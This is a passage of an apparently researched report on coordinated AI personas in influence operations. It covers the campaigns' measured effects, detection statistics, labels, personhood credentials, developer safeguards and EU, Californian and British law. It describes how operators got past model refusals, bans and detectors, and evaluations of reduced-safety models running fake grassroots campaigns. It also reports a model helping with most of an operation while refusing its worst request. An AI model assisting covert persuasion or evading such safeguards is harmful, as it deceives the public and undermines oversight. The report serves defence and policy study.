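The likely effect of these posts also depends on who saw them. In the earlier example with two users, opposing personas widened the gap because each user saw personas from only one side. If everyone saw IntelEye's posts for and against Netanyahu in equal numbers, they might have largely cancelled each other out, or just prolonged an ordinary argument. Published accounts do not show how the company's posts were distributed, so they are evidence that an operator posted on both sides, but not that it polarised anyone.

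The Dark Clark operators impersonated one party to provoke another. They claimed to have sent a forged message from a Peruvian education authority, asking schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist Stepan Bandera, a divisive figure in Polish-Ukrainian history. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It concluded that the forgery had drawn on and added to historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

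A trick like this doesn't require faking a consensus. If it works, a Polish reader thinks worse of the people who supposedly hold the forged view, rather than adopting it. The danger is affective polarisation, but nobody seems to have measured whether the stories made Poles and Ukrainians dislike each other more.

American investigators concluded that the 2016 Russian operation also aimed to deepen divisions, but an operator can publish material for both sides and still reach mainly one of them. If the operation had reached both camps, strong Democrats and strong Republicans should both have had many Russian posts in their feeds. Eady and colleagues instead found that exposure rose steadily from strong Democrats to strong Republicans.

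### Production and persuasion

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, separates AI's effect on the production of propaganda from its effect on persuasion. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The article's examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles.

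Most of these examples are office work, much like the internal reports in Dark Clark. The table shows that the documented cases support DiResta's distinction.

| Campaign | Automation | Coordination | Reach | Engagement | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia on Twitter, 2016 | Mostly human work | Many accounts, one operator | 32 million potentially exposed, very unevenly | 1.4 million likes, retweets and replies | None detected |
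| Commercial persona service | AI wrote comments and chose reactions | More than 100 personas | Contact with tens of thousands of accounts | Nothing went viral | Not measured |
| High Five | AI wrote comments | Comments clustered on its own channels | Little sign of real uptake | Single digits at most | Not measured |
| Dark Clark | AI wrote reports and some forgeries | Front organisation with real staff | Press in several countries | Fact-checks and official denials | Not measured |
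| Bogus Bylines | AI polished articles and wrote comments | Seven invented journalists | About a dozen outlets | Low for comments | Not measured |
| Iranian agents | Every stage, according to officials | Network of invented Americans | Nearly 80,000 followers | Not known | Not measured |
| IntelEye | Agents ran accounts | About 1,000 working accounts | Not known | Low, according to the company | Not measured |

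AI does much more of the work in these campaigns than it did in 2016, but their reach has not grown with it. The two campaigns with the clearest reach, the 2016 operation and Dark Clark, depended heavily on people. However, a few cases exposed by different investigators can't establish a trend, and the most successful operators may not have been caught.

A rough calculation suggests that the Iranian agents' direct effect on national opinion might be very small. Suppose the 80,000 followers were all different American adults, and each moved as far as people did after the open conversation about basic income (0.36 standard deviations). Averaged over some 270 million American adults, the shift would be about 0.0001 standard deviations. The effect could matter more if the followers lived in one closely contested district, or if the posts reached many other people.

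Campaigns can also have consequences without persuading their readers. Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who use social media to gauge public sentiment may mistake a synthetic consensus for national opinion. The Iranian accounts often tagged journalists and politicians, possibly to create this impression, although the reporting doesn't establish that they succeeded. The *Science* article adds that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a successful deception can create as much confusion as the deception itself. Investigators who publicise a crude campaign could therefore give it an audience it had failed to reach.

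Researchers could measure persuasion by repeating the 2016 study during a current campaign, with a much larger panel of users who agree to share their feeds and answer surveys. If 1% of users were heavily exposed again, a simple comparison would need about 6,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the open conversation. It would need about 160,000 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, the estimate for people who actually met the covert chatbot's arguments. Surveying the panel before the campaign as well would reduce both numbers, but the second would probably still be too large for an ordinary academic survey. Platforms already hold records of who saw which posts, so they could find and survey the most exposed users.

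## Platform safeguards and how well they have been tested

Platforms could try to counter coordinated AI personas by keeping one operator from opening many accounts, removing the accounts before many people see them, or changing how much weight readers give to agreement among the accounts. Researchers have tested detectors on real and planted campaigns, and labels on about 3,000 people. The evidence for the other measures is thinner and mostly indirect.

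| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting coordination | People meeting the personas | Tests on known and planted campaigns |
| Caps on bots, personhood credentials | One operator running many accounts | Arguments about design |
| AI labels | People treating an AI voice like a human one | Experiments with one message or one chatbot |
| Disclosing common control | People counting one source several times | Related experiments |
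| Evidence rules, pauses | People yielding to agreement without checking it | Tests on AI agents; older psychology |
| Warnings, training | People mistaking a staged majority for a real one | Related experiments |

### How investigators detect coordination

Each account in a campaign may look ordinary, so investigators compare accounts with one another. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, describe a method with six steps:

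1. Choose the traces to compare. The team used reposts, hashtags and web links. Other detectors use timing, wording or the accounts that a user targets.
2. Connect each account to every item it shared and count how often it did so.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is, from 0 to 1, giving rare items more weight. An item that n of N accounts have used gets the weight ln(1 + N/n). Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 have shared has a weight of 1.1, and a link that five have shared has a weight of 5.3.
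4. Estimate how similar the pair would be by chance. A program deals out the items at random 100,000 times, keeping each account about as active and each item about as popular as before. If 40 of these random draws are at least as similar as the real pair, the p-value is 41/100,001, or about 0.0004.
5. Multiply the pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links.
6. Combine each account's results across all its partners and rank the accounts by suspicion.

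The comparison with chance is essential because very active accounts resemble one another even without coordination. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the very active pair.

The output is a ranking, and a high rank does not prove coordination. A set of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs, so some 500,000 pairs would have a p-value below 0.01 even if every account acted independently. Silva and colleagues did not correct for this, and they do not treat the final scores as probabilities.

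The method was tested on nine state-backed campaigns that the platform had already identified. The main measure, the AUC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best version averaged about 0.75, ranging from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the detector usually rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's.

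Even these figures leave out many accounts, because the method cannot assess accounts that have shared too few items. Only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts had shared enough, and fewer than 4% of the ordinary ones had. A new persona could therefore influence people for some time before such a detector could assess it.

### Finding accounts that post AI-written text

Another approach is to look for AI-written text. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. When classifying single posts, their best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on the team's own test data but only 0.71 on posts by real AI-powered bots on Twitter.

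The results were much better when the team averaged the scores of all an account's posts. The best detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the Twitter bots, and about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account. However, those bots used older models, and researchers had originally found them because they revealed themselves as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that today's bots may be much harder to spot.

AI-written text is also weak evidence of a campaign. A check for it may flag someone who uses a chatbot to translate their posts, and it would miss a paid poster who writes every word themselves. The team opposes automatic bans and wants a person to review any penalty.

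In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether detectors could find coordination among AI-written channels. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to their copy of the data. They published none of the invented posts on Telegram. Because they had created the campaigns themselves, they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaigns.

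The most successful detector tested compared the meaning of posts, including across languages. When set to find 80% of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels if the campaign pushed its message often, but 16.6% if the campaign was quieter. With ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones, it would correctly flag eight in both cases, with fewer than one false alarm for the louder campaign and about 32 for the quieter one. Operators can adapt to whatever a detector measures, so error rates from one campaign may not hold for the next.

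In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this, and every detector failed. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the whole platform looked like one campaign. Simulated audiences show the same tendency to converge, which makes them a poor guide to polarisation. Planting simulated campaigns in real data seems a better way to test detectors.

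Another problem in the simulation was that some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims, and the detector then flagged several of them as members of the campaign. A platform that acted on such flags would punish people who had been persuaded by the campaign but were not part of it.

### What a small error rate means on a large platform

Campaign accounts are usually a small minority, so even a good detector's flags are often wrong. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 900 of the 1,000 coordinated accounts and 1,980 of the 99,000 others, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the percentage of accounts that are coordinated.

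| Coordinated accounts among 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

In the middle row, nine in ten flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 0.1% of ordinary accounts. The platform could instead require a second detector to confirm each flag. If that detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, 810 coordinated accounts and about 40 others would remain flagged, so 95% of the flags would be correct. But the two detectors will probably make some of the same mistakes. Activists who share the same links, for example, will often use similar words at similar times, and may trigger both.

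Published tests can hide this problem because campaign accounts are far more common in them than on a real platform. In the data Silva and colleagues used, campaign accounts made up about half of the accounts the method could score.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied a research platform with 80 bots and 225 human accounts, 86 of them active. The bots had learned to spread messages while avoiding an automatic detector. Over five days, participants reported accounts they suspected. When the team gave more weight to reports from people who had proved good at spotting bots, 67% of the flagged accounts were bots, and this method found 51% of all the bots. Of the accounts that off-the-shelf AI detectors flagged, between 35% and 56% were bots.

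The AI detectors performed worse than their accuracy figures suggest. One called every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, so about half of the accounts it judged must have been bots. The others did little better than guessing. The published accuracy of the users' reports is consistent with a sample of 80 bots and the 86 active people, if users wrongly flagged about 20 of those people. If users made mistakes at that rate on a platform where 1% of accounts were bots, only about 2% of the accounts they flagged would be bots.

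User reports may still be a useful reason to examine an account more closely. Of the accounts that participants reported once, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those they reported four times, though only seven accounts had four reports. Reports and AI detectors tended to find different bots. Once the team had trained the detectors on data from the same platform, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

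Removing most of a campaign's personas may not remove most of its social pressure. If a platform removes 45 of 50 personas in a discussion, five remain, as many as in the largest groups in the Singapore experiment. On the curve Latané and Davis fitted to their newspaper petition, five voices have about 40% of the influence of fifty. The campaign loses far more of its reach, because the removed personas posted most of its messages.

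### When real people act together

Statistical detection can reveal coordination but not deception. Suppose a town's residents learn that their drinking water is contaminated, and within an hour hundreds of them share the same council document, use the same hashtag and complain to the same officials. A detector would correctly flag them as not acting independently. But this is not coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the residents are not hiding who they are or who organised them.

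Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for topics, communities or changes over time, so it may mistake shared interests for coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) reduced this risk by keeping only strong similarities and accounts with many close matches. This stricter filtering misses campaign accounts with fewer matches.

False alarms also affect some political groups more than others. With the quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis's detector flagged 27% of Iran-aligned channels, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian or Arab channels and no Israeli channels. A simpler detector that compared wording had a different bias. During the Iran-Israel war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian or Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels the percentages are rough, but they show that a detector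 can be unfair to one side without using any political information. Channels that relay the same news sources are especially likely to look coordinated.

A flag should therefore start an investigation into whether one hidden operator controls the accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history, its changing position in the network and who influences whom. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose flags promptly and let people contest them. They also propose that platforms give artificial likes and shares less weight when ranking posts. This would penalise wrongly flagged people less than a ban, but it could still keep the residents' warning about their water from spreading.

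### Caps on the number of bots

Song and colleagues suggest limiting how many bots each organisation may run on a platform. They did not test such a limit, and their results make it hard to choose a number. Three agents with a shared script moved opinions in their experiment, and a limit of ten per organisation would still allow a larger group than any they studied.

A limit on the number of bots in each discussion would address the concern better. Five bots in one thread can look like a majority, whereas a shop could run a hundred customer-service bots without any customer ever meeting two of them. The limit would also rule out some useful services, such as a study tool in which several AI characters debate a historical question, but a platform could exempt services that users have chosen to join.

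Song and colleagues also want platforms to monitor how bots reinforce one another, instead of checking only what each bot posts. This proposal has more support. A campaign can run without any single post breaking a rule, and Trokhymovych and colleagues got much better results when they combined evidence from many posts. Combining evidence across accounts could help similarly, but it would also pose the risks to real movements described above.

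Any cap depends on knowing who controls each account. A register might be enough for bots that companies openly declare. Hidden personas pose as separate people, so the platform would need another way to tell whether they really are separate people.

### Proving that an account belongs to a separate person

A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital token that lets someone show they are a real person without giving their name. In a typical design, an issuer such as a government office checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential. The issuer might use identity papers or a biometric such as an iris scan. The applicant then stores the credential on a phone.

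When the person joins a platform, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential. The phone also creates a code that is the same every time on that platform but different on every other one. The platform can therefore refuse a second account for the same person without learning who they are, and two platforms cannot match their users by comparing codes.

The credential would make it harder for one operator to open a thousand accounts. However, it shows only that a person obtained it, and that person could still let an AI agent run their account. The credential would also do little about "cyborg propaganda", which relies on real people's accounts.

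Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they list several drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity papers. Biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names may endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously and checking them again from time to time.

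Anonymity would still depend on the issuer. If the issuer kept records linking credentials to accounts, a government might be able to demand them. A credential system also makes wrongful bans more serious, because someone who loses their only permitted account cannot open another.

The *Science* article also suggests a symbolic subscription fee. At a dollar a month, an operator with 10,000 accounts, the number IntelEye said it had bought, would pay $10,000 a month. The fee might stop a small fraudster but probably not a state. Some people also cannot afford a dollar a month or have no way to pay online.

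### Labels that identify AI

Labels are the best-tested safeguard, and on average they have done little to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). Almost everyone in the AI-label group believed the label.

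*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested chatbot labels in conversation. In July 2026, just before a European duty to disclose chatbots took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what each participant learned about it.

| What people learned | Movement towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
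| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That it was AI | 13.1 |
| That it was AI, which side it would argue for, and its instructions | 6.3 |

Between 98% and 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so those who saw the label learned nothing new from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that labels may matter more in a social media feed, where readers often don't know who wrote a post.

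The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is closer to that situation, since only 31% of people who saw no label thought AI had written the message. But the messages in that experiment relied on facts and expert opinion. A post by a supposed neighbour or crime survivor depends on who is speaking, and readers would have good reason to discount it once they knew the person did not exist. Gallegos and colleagues expect that AI labels might weaken more personal messages like these.

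The Singapore experiment gives reason to doubt that AI labels are enough when people face groups of agents. Some participants felt pressure from agents they knew were AI. But Song and colleagues had no comparison group of participants who believed the agents were human, so they could not measure whether knowing the agents were AI reduced the effect.

### Disclosing who controls the voices

Disclosure worked better when it covered the purpose of the conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's aim and instructions changed their opinions about half as much as the others. They also thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The instructions they saw told the chatbot to hide its goal, which may have aroused suspicion. The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from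 that suspicion and how much from knowing the goal.

A notice that one operator runs all the personas would also tell people something they might not guess from an AI label. Whether it would reduce the personas' influence more than the label does depends partly on why agreement persuades people. If they had counted the personas' opinions as separate judgements, the notice should make them much less confident that those opinions are right.

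People may not make this adjustment. In four experiments by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), published in *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on the same source as when the sources were independent. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports a successful replication, but FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2023.

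Explaining where evidence comes from seems to help readers judge how much agreement between posts is worth. RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe* describes people who read posts backed by polls. When they understood that pollsters had gathered their evidence independently, they were more convinced by several separate polls than by repeated use of one, though they still gave the repeated poll some weight. A notice that accounts are under common control might therefore need to explain why that matters, for example: "One organisation runs these five accounts. Their agreement is not independent evidence."

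Even people who fully understand a notice might still feel uncomfortable being outnumbered. Researchers could test this by having people debate with the same five agents and randomly varying what they are told. One group would learn only that the agents are AI, a second would also learn that one organisation controls them, and a third would learn both facts and that the organisation is trying to change participants' minds. The experiment should measure how much pressure people feel as well as their opinions. With about 250 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

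Platforms can require companies that run bots openly to disclose this information, but the operator of a hidden campaign will not volunteer it. Platforms would first have to detect the coordination, which is error-prone.

### Changing how people see agreement

Lee and Lee treat the influence of several agents as a problem of interface design and propose three measures. They did not test these measures, but studies of AI agents and older psychology experiments give some idea of how each might work.

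The simplest safeguard is to show whether agents share tools, memory or sources. An interface could go further and adjust how much each agent's vote counts. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes a method that weights each agent by one divided by the number of agents built on the same model, so that five agents on one model count as one vote. This requires knowing which model each agent uses, and it would also discount unrelated users who chose the same model.

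Another method in the same paper reduces the weight of agents that often give the same answers. It needs no information about their origin, but it may penalise agents that agree because they reached the right answer independently. A third method looks for agents that make the same mistakes. It fails when the related agents are in the majority, because their shared answer is then treated as correct. A platform that judged accounts against the apparent consensus could make the same error with coordinated personas.

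Lee and Lee also propose a "firewall" that would require agents to have outside evidence, not just disagreement from other agents, before changing their position. Results from *POIROT* (2026) suggest why this could help. AI agents voted on which of them had caused a failure, either independently or after reading one another's self-assessments. Reading the self-assessments made the agents more unanimous in every test, but accuracy fell by up to 49 percentage points in some cases and rose slightly in others.

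The firewall would suit honest services whose agents might otherwise copy one another's mistakes. It would do little against an operator who writes the script, since that operator decides whether to install it. Requiring outside evidence is also only a partial safeguard. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when another AI agent checked their conclusions against the original material. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added.

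The remaining proposal is for the interface to pause when it detects that agents are quickly converging or that the user is becoming much more confident. It could then ask the user to reflect or give a reason, or delay showing how many agents agree. A related design would have users record their own opinion before they see anyone else's. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing down and signing an answer first made students much less likely to follow the group. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered before they saw any advice and often switched anyway, so an unsigned first answer may offer little protection.

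Commitment also makes people slower to abandon a mistake. Lee and Lee warn that pauses take mental effort and suggest saving them for important decisions. A forum that interrupted every argument would probably lose its users, but a short delay before an AI service gives financial advice might be acceptable.

### Warnings that users control

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and briefly explain why. Users could hide these posts or move them down their feed. The software could score posts on the user's own device, so the platform would not learn what the user had chosen to avoid. Users could also share anonymous feedback as an early warning, although the team notes that a swarm could file false reports against its opponents.

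A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken ban, but it is still an accusation. With the detector in the earlier example, more than two thirds of the accounts with warnings would be innocent, so a platform could honestly say only that about one in three such accounts belongs to a campaign. Readers might ignore a warning that weak, but a stronger one would mislead them. The platform could let readers judge for themselves by showing the reason for the warning, such as twenty accounts posting the same claim within a minute.

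The *Science* article also considers openly labelled defensive agents that would respond to a verified campaign, and calls them perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure because governments could use them to suppress dissent. If openly artificial agents can make people feel outnumbered, as the Singapore results suggest, a group of defensive agents could also put pressure on people, even if everything they posted was true.

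### Training and younger users

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Schroeder and colleagues recommend it against swarms but cite no test of it against fake consensus. The experiment with polls is encouraging because people made better use of agreement once they understood where the evidence came from.

Experience alone may not teach people much about spotting bots. La Gatta and colleagues' participants did not become measurably better at it over five days, but nobody told them whether their reports were correct, so training with immediate feedback might work better. The training should also include examples of real majorities, because people who learn to distrust every crowd will resist fake consensus but also dismiss neighbours who really do agree. A good test would check whether training widens the gap between trust in independent voices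 and trust in coordinated ones.

Song and colleagues recommend extra protection for younger and less educated users, but the evidence that they need it is mixed. In the Singapore experiment, younger people were more susceptible in some groups but not in others. La Gatta and colleagues found that people under 35 were worse at spotting bots than older people, scoring 0.34 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding bots and avoiding false alarms. But people with a master's degree did worse than those with less education, scoring 0.07 against 0.54, though the less educated group had only 14 people.

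These studies involved adults, so they are poor evidence about children. AI labels may not help younger people much. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label made messages about 3 points less persuasive than the human label among older participants, but not across the whole sample. Safeguards that apply only below a certain age would also require a platform to check everyone's age, which would raise many of the same privacy and access problems as personhood credentials.

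## Safeguards through AI developers, law and public oversight

A social platform can act on a persona only once the persona has an account. An AI developer may notice the operation earlier, while the operator is still drafting posts. Lawmakers can place duties on developers, operators and platforms. But most of these controls work only if someone can see what the operator is doing or find out who the operator is.

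### Developers' rules and tests

In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI described such operations as attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them or what they want. Invented citizens who post only true statements fit this description because they hide who is behind them. When OpenAI banned two groups of accounts in June 2026, it called the debate they had joined "legitimate" but objected to their joining it covertly.

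According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), customers may not use its model Claude to run deceptive political campaigns or to create fake digital content that influences political discourse, but they may use it for ordinary campaign material. The company trains Claude to refuse forbidden requests, uses automatic classifiers to detect signs of abuse, and has a team that investigates coordinated operations and closes accounts.

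In April, Anthropic tested two models on 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. It also simulated longer conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single requests handled appropriately | 100% | 99.8% |
| Influence-operation conversations handled appropriately | 94% | 90% |

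Sonnet's 99.8% reflects a single mistake in 600. The failure rates in the longer conversations, 6% for Opus and 10% for Sonnet, matter more because an operator can always start again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten conversations would be 46% for Opus and 65% for Sonnet. But each attempt also gives the company another chance to notice, and the models customers use have extra instructions and monitoring.

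Anthropic also began testing whether a model could run a whole campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes a simulated social platform with moderators and other obstacles. The model has to carry out tasks there, such as running a fake grassroots campaign to discourage voting. To measure ability rather than willingness, Anthropic used versions of its models with reduced safety training. In April, two of them completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. The normal versions refused nearly every task.

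Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the version without safeguards was well below the level needed to run an operation autonomously. Anthropic had updated the test, so this does not mean that Opus 5 was less capable than the April models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that a version with reduced safety training was better at running campaigns than Opus 5. The finished Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations, so newer models do not automatically have better safeguards.

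### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Refusals apply to individual requests, but the harm in a campaign often comes from how the pieces are used together. If a campaign needs 200 mild opinions about a local dispute, each one is an ordinary writing task with no obvious grounds for refusal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations in which Claude refused the worst request but helped with much of the rest. In one, it refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources. Account monitoring is better suited to such operations than refusing individual requests, because investigators can look at all of an account's requests together. Even so, Anthropic found the Central African Republic operation only after a tip from outside researchers.

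Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week broke the company's election rules, or about five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare. But the share of conversations is a poor measure of the number of personas, since one account can write for hundreds of them.

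### Why open-weight models escape these controls

A ban closes an account at only one company, so the banned user can still try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Users can also get around bans by country with VPNs, which disguise where they are connecting from. The Russian users whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 had done this, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

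Still, a company that hosts its own model has real control over how it is used. The trained parameters stay on the company's servers, and every request passes through its systems, where a classifier can block it and staff can investigate it. An operator who downloads an open-weight model runs it on other machines, so the developer has no requests to check and no account to close. The downloaded model has been trained to refuse some requests, but the operator can weaken that with further training, and nobody can recall the copy. A licence may forbid deceptive use, but the developer has no routine way of detecting a breach.

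Developers could leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model before releasing it, but persuasion is much harder to leave out because arguing in a believable voice is a skill close to writing.

Operators of the campaigns that the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 had already moved to open-weight models, usually with the safeguards off. In their October article on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers produced political messages cheaply, but they point out that this does not establish the cost of a complete campaign. Some state-linked operators were still using ChatGPT and Claude this year despite the risk of exposure, so hosted models probably offer them something that open-weight models do not. Developers' controls are therefore worth having, but other safeguards are also needed.

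### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), all of these conditions have to hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
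4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An operator can breach the Act without intending the harm. But the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly as damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, and a changed opinion about a planning application is not obviously any of these. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

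The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026 and do not require proof of harm. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks.

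Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The ban and the transparency duties apply to open-source systems too.

EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply and lists harmful manipulation among those risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code.

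Platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Every year, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to public debate and elections, including risks from "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of the service. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2024, it opened a case against TikTok over its handling of such risks around Romania's presidential election. The Act does not require platforms to delete lawful opinions.

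### California and the United Kingdom

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrow. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. An account counts as a bot only if all or substantially all of its activity does not come from a person. The law places no duty on platforms.

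British law takes a different approach and depends mainly on whom the operator works for. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person acting for a foreign power can commit a crime by misrepresenting their identity or purpose if they intend to interfere with matters such as political participation, or are reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has also required platforms to take proportionate steps to keep certain offences, including foreign interference, off their services.

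### Two hundred personas in a local dispute

Suppose a foreign operator runs 200 undisclosed personas that argue about a planned wind farm, half in favour and half against, and every post is a lawful opinion. The main duties would depend on where the wind farm is.

| | European Union | California | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Mark generated text; assess systemic risks if the model is powerful enough | None under the bot law | No specific duty to disclose bots |
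| Operator | Tell people they are dealing with AI; stop altogether if the conditions of the ban are met | Disclose the bots if the aim is to influence a vote or a sale | Avoid deceptive interference on behalf of a foreign power |
| Platform | If very large, assess and reduce risks from inauthentic use | None under the bot law | Assess the risk of foreign interference and remove it when found |

The European ban probably wouldn't apply. The technique is deceptive, since residents think they are hearing from 200 neighbours, but a regulator would also have to show that the deception impaired people's decisions and was at least likely to cause significant harm. With personas on both sides, it isn't clear which decision the operator wanted. The eight-week chatbot study needed a control group and more than 2,500 people to detect a small shift, and a regulator looking at one town would have neither.

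Article 50 of the EU AI Act is easier to apply, and it covers foreign operators if people in the EU use the system's output. An operator who builds the personas on a downloaded model may count as the provider of a new AI system, and so have to design it to tell people they are interacting with an AI. If staff approve each post before it appears, the operator could argue that residents are not interacting with an AI system. The duty to disclose that published text is AI-generated might still apply, though it is debatable whether an opinion in a comment thread is meant to inform the public.

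California's law does not apply if the council decides on the wind farm, however many bots take part. If there is a referendum, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the operator intended to influence votes, and the operator could cite the 100 personas on the other side as evidence against that.

British law applies best to coordinated AI personas when a foreign government is paying for them, because it treats the use of false identities as the wrong, even if every post is a lawful opinion. But it would not cover a private company using them to stir up trouble for its own reasons. Platforms have to decide whether to act, usually without being able to see who is paying.

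The platform's duties are also weaker than they look. A local forum is far below the EU's threshold of 45 million users for systemic-risk duties. On a very large service, 200 accounts arguing about one wind farm would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk, even if they dominated the town's discussion.

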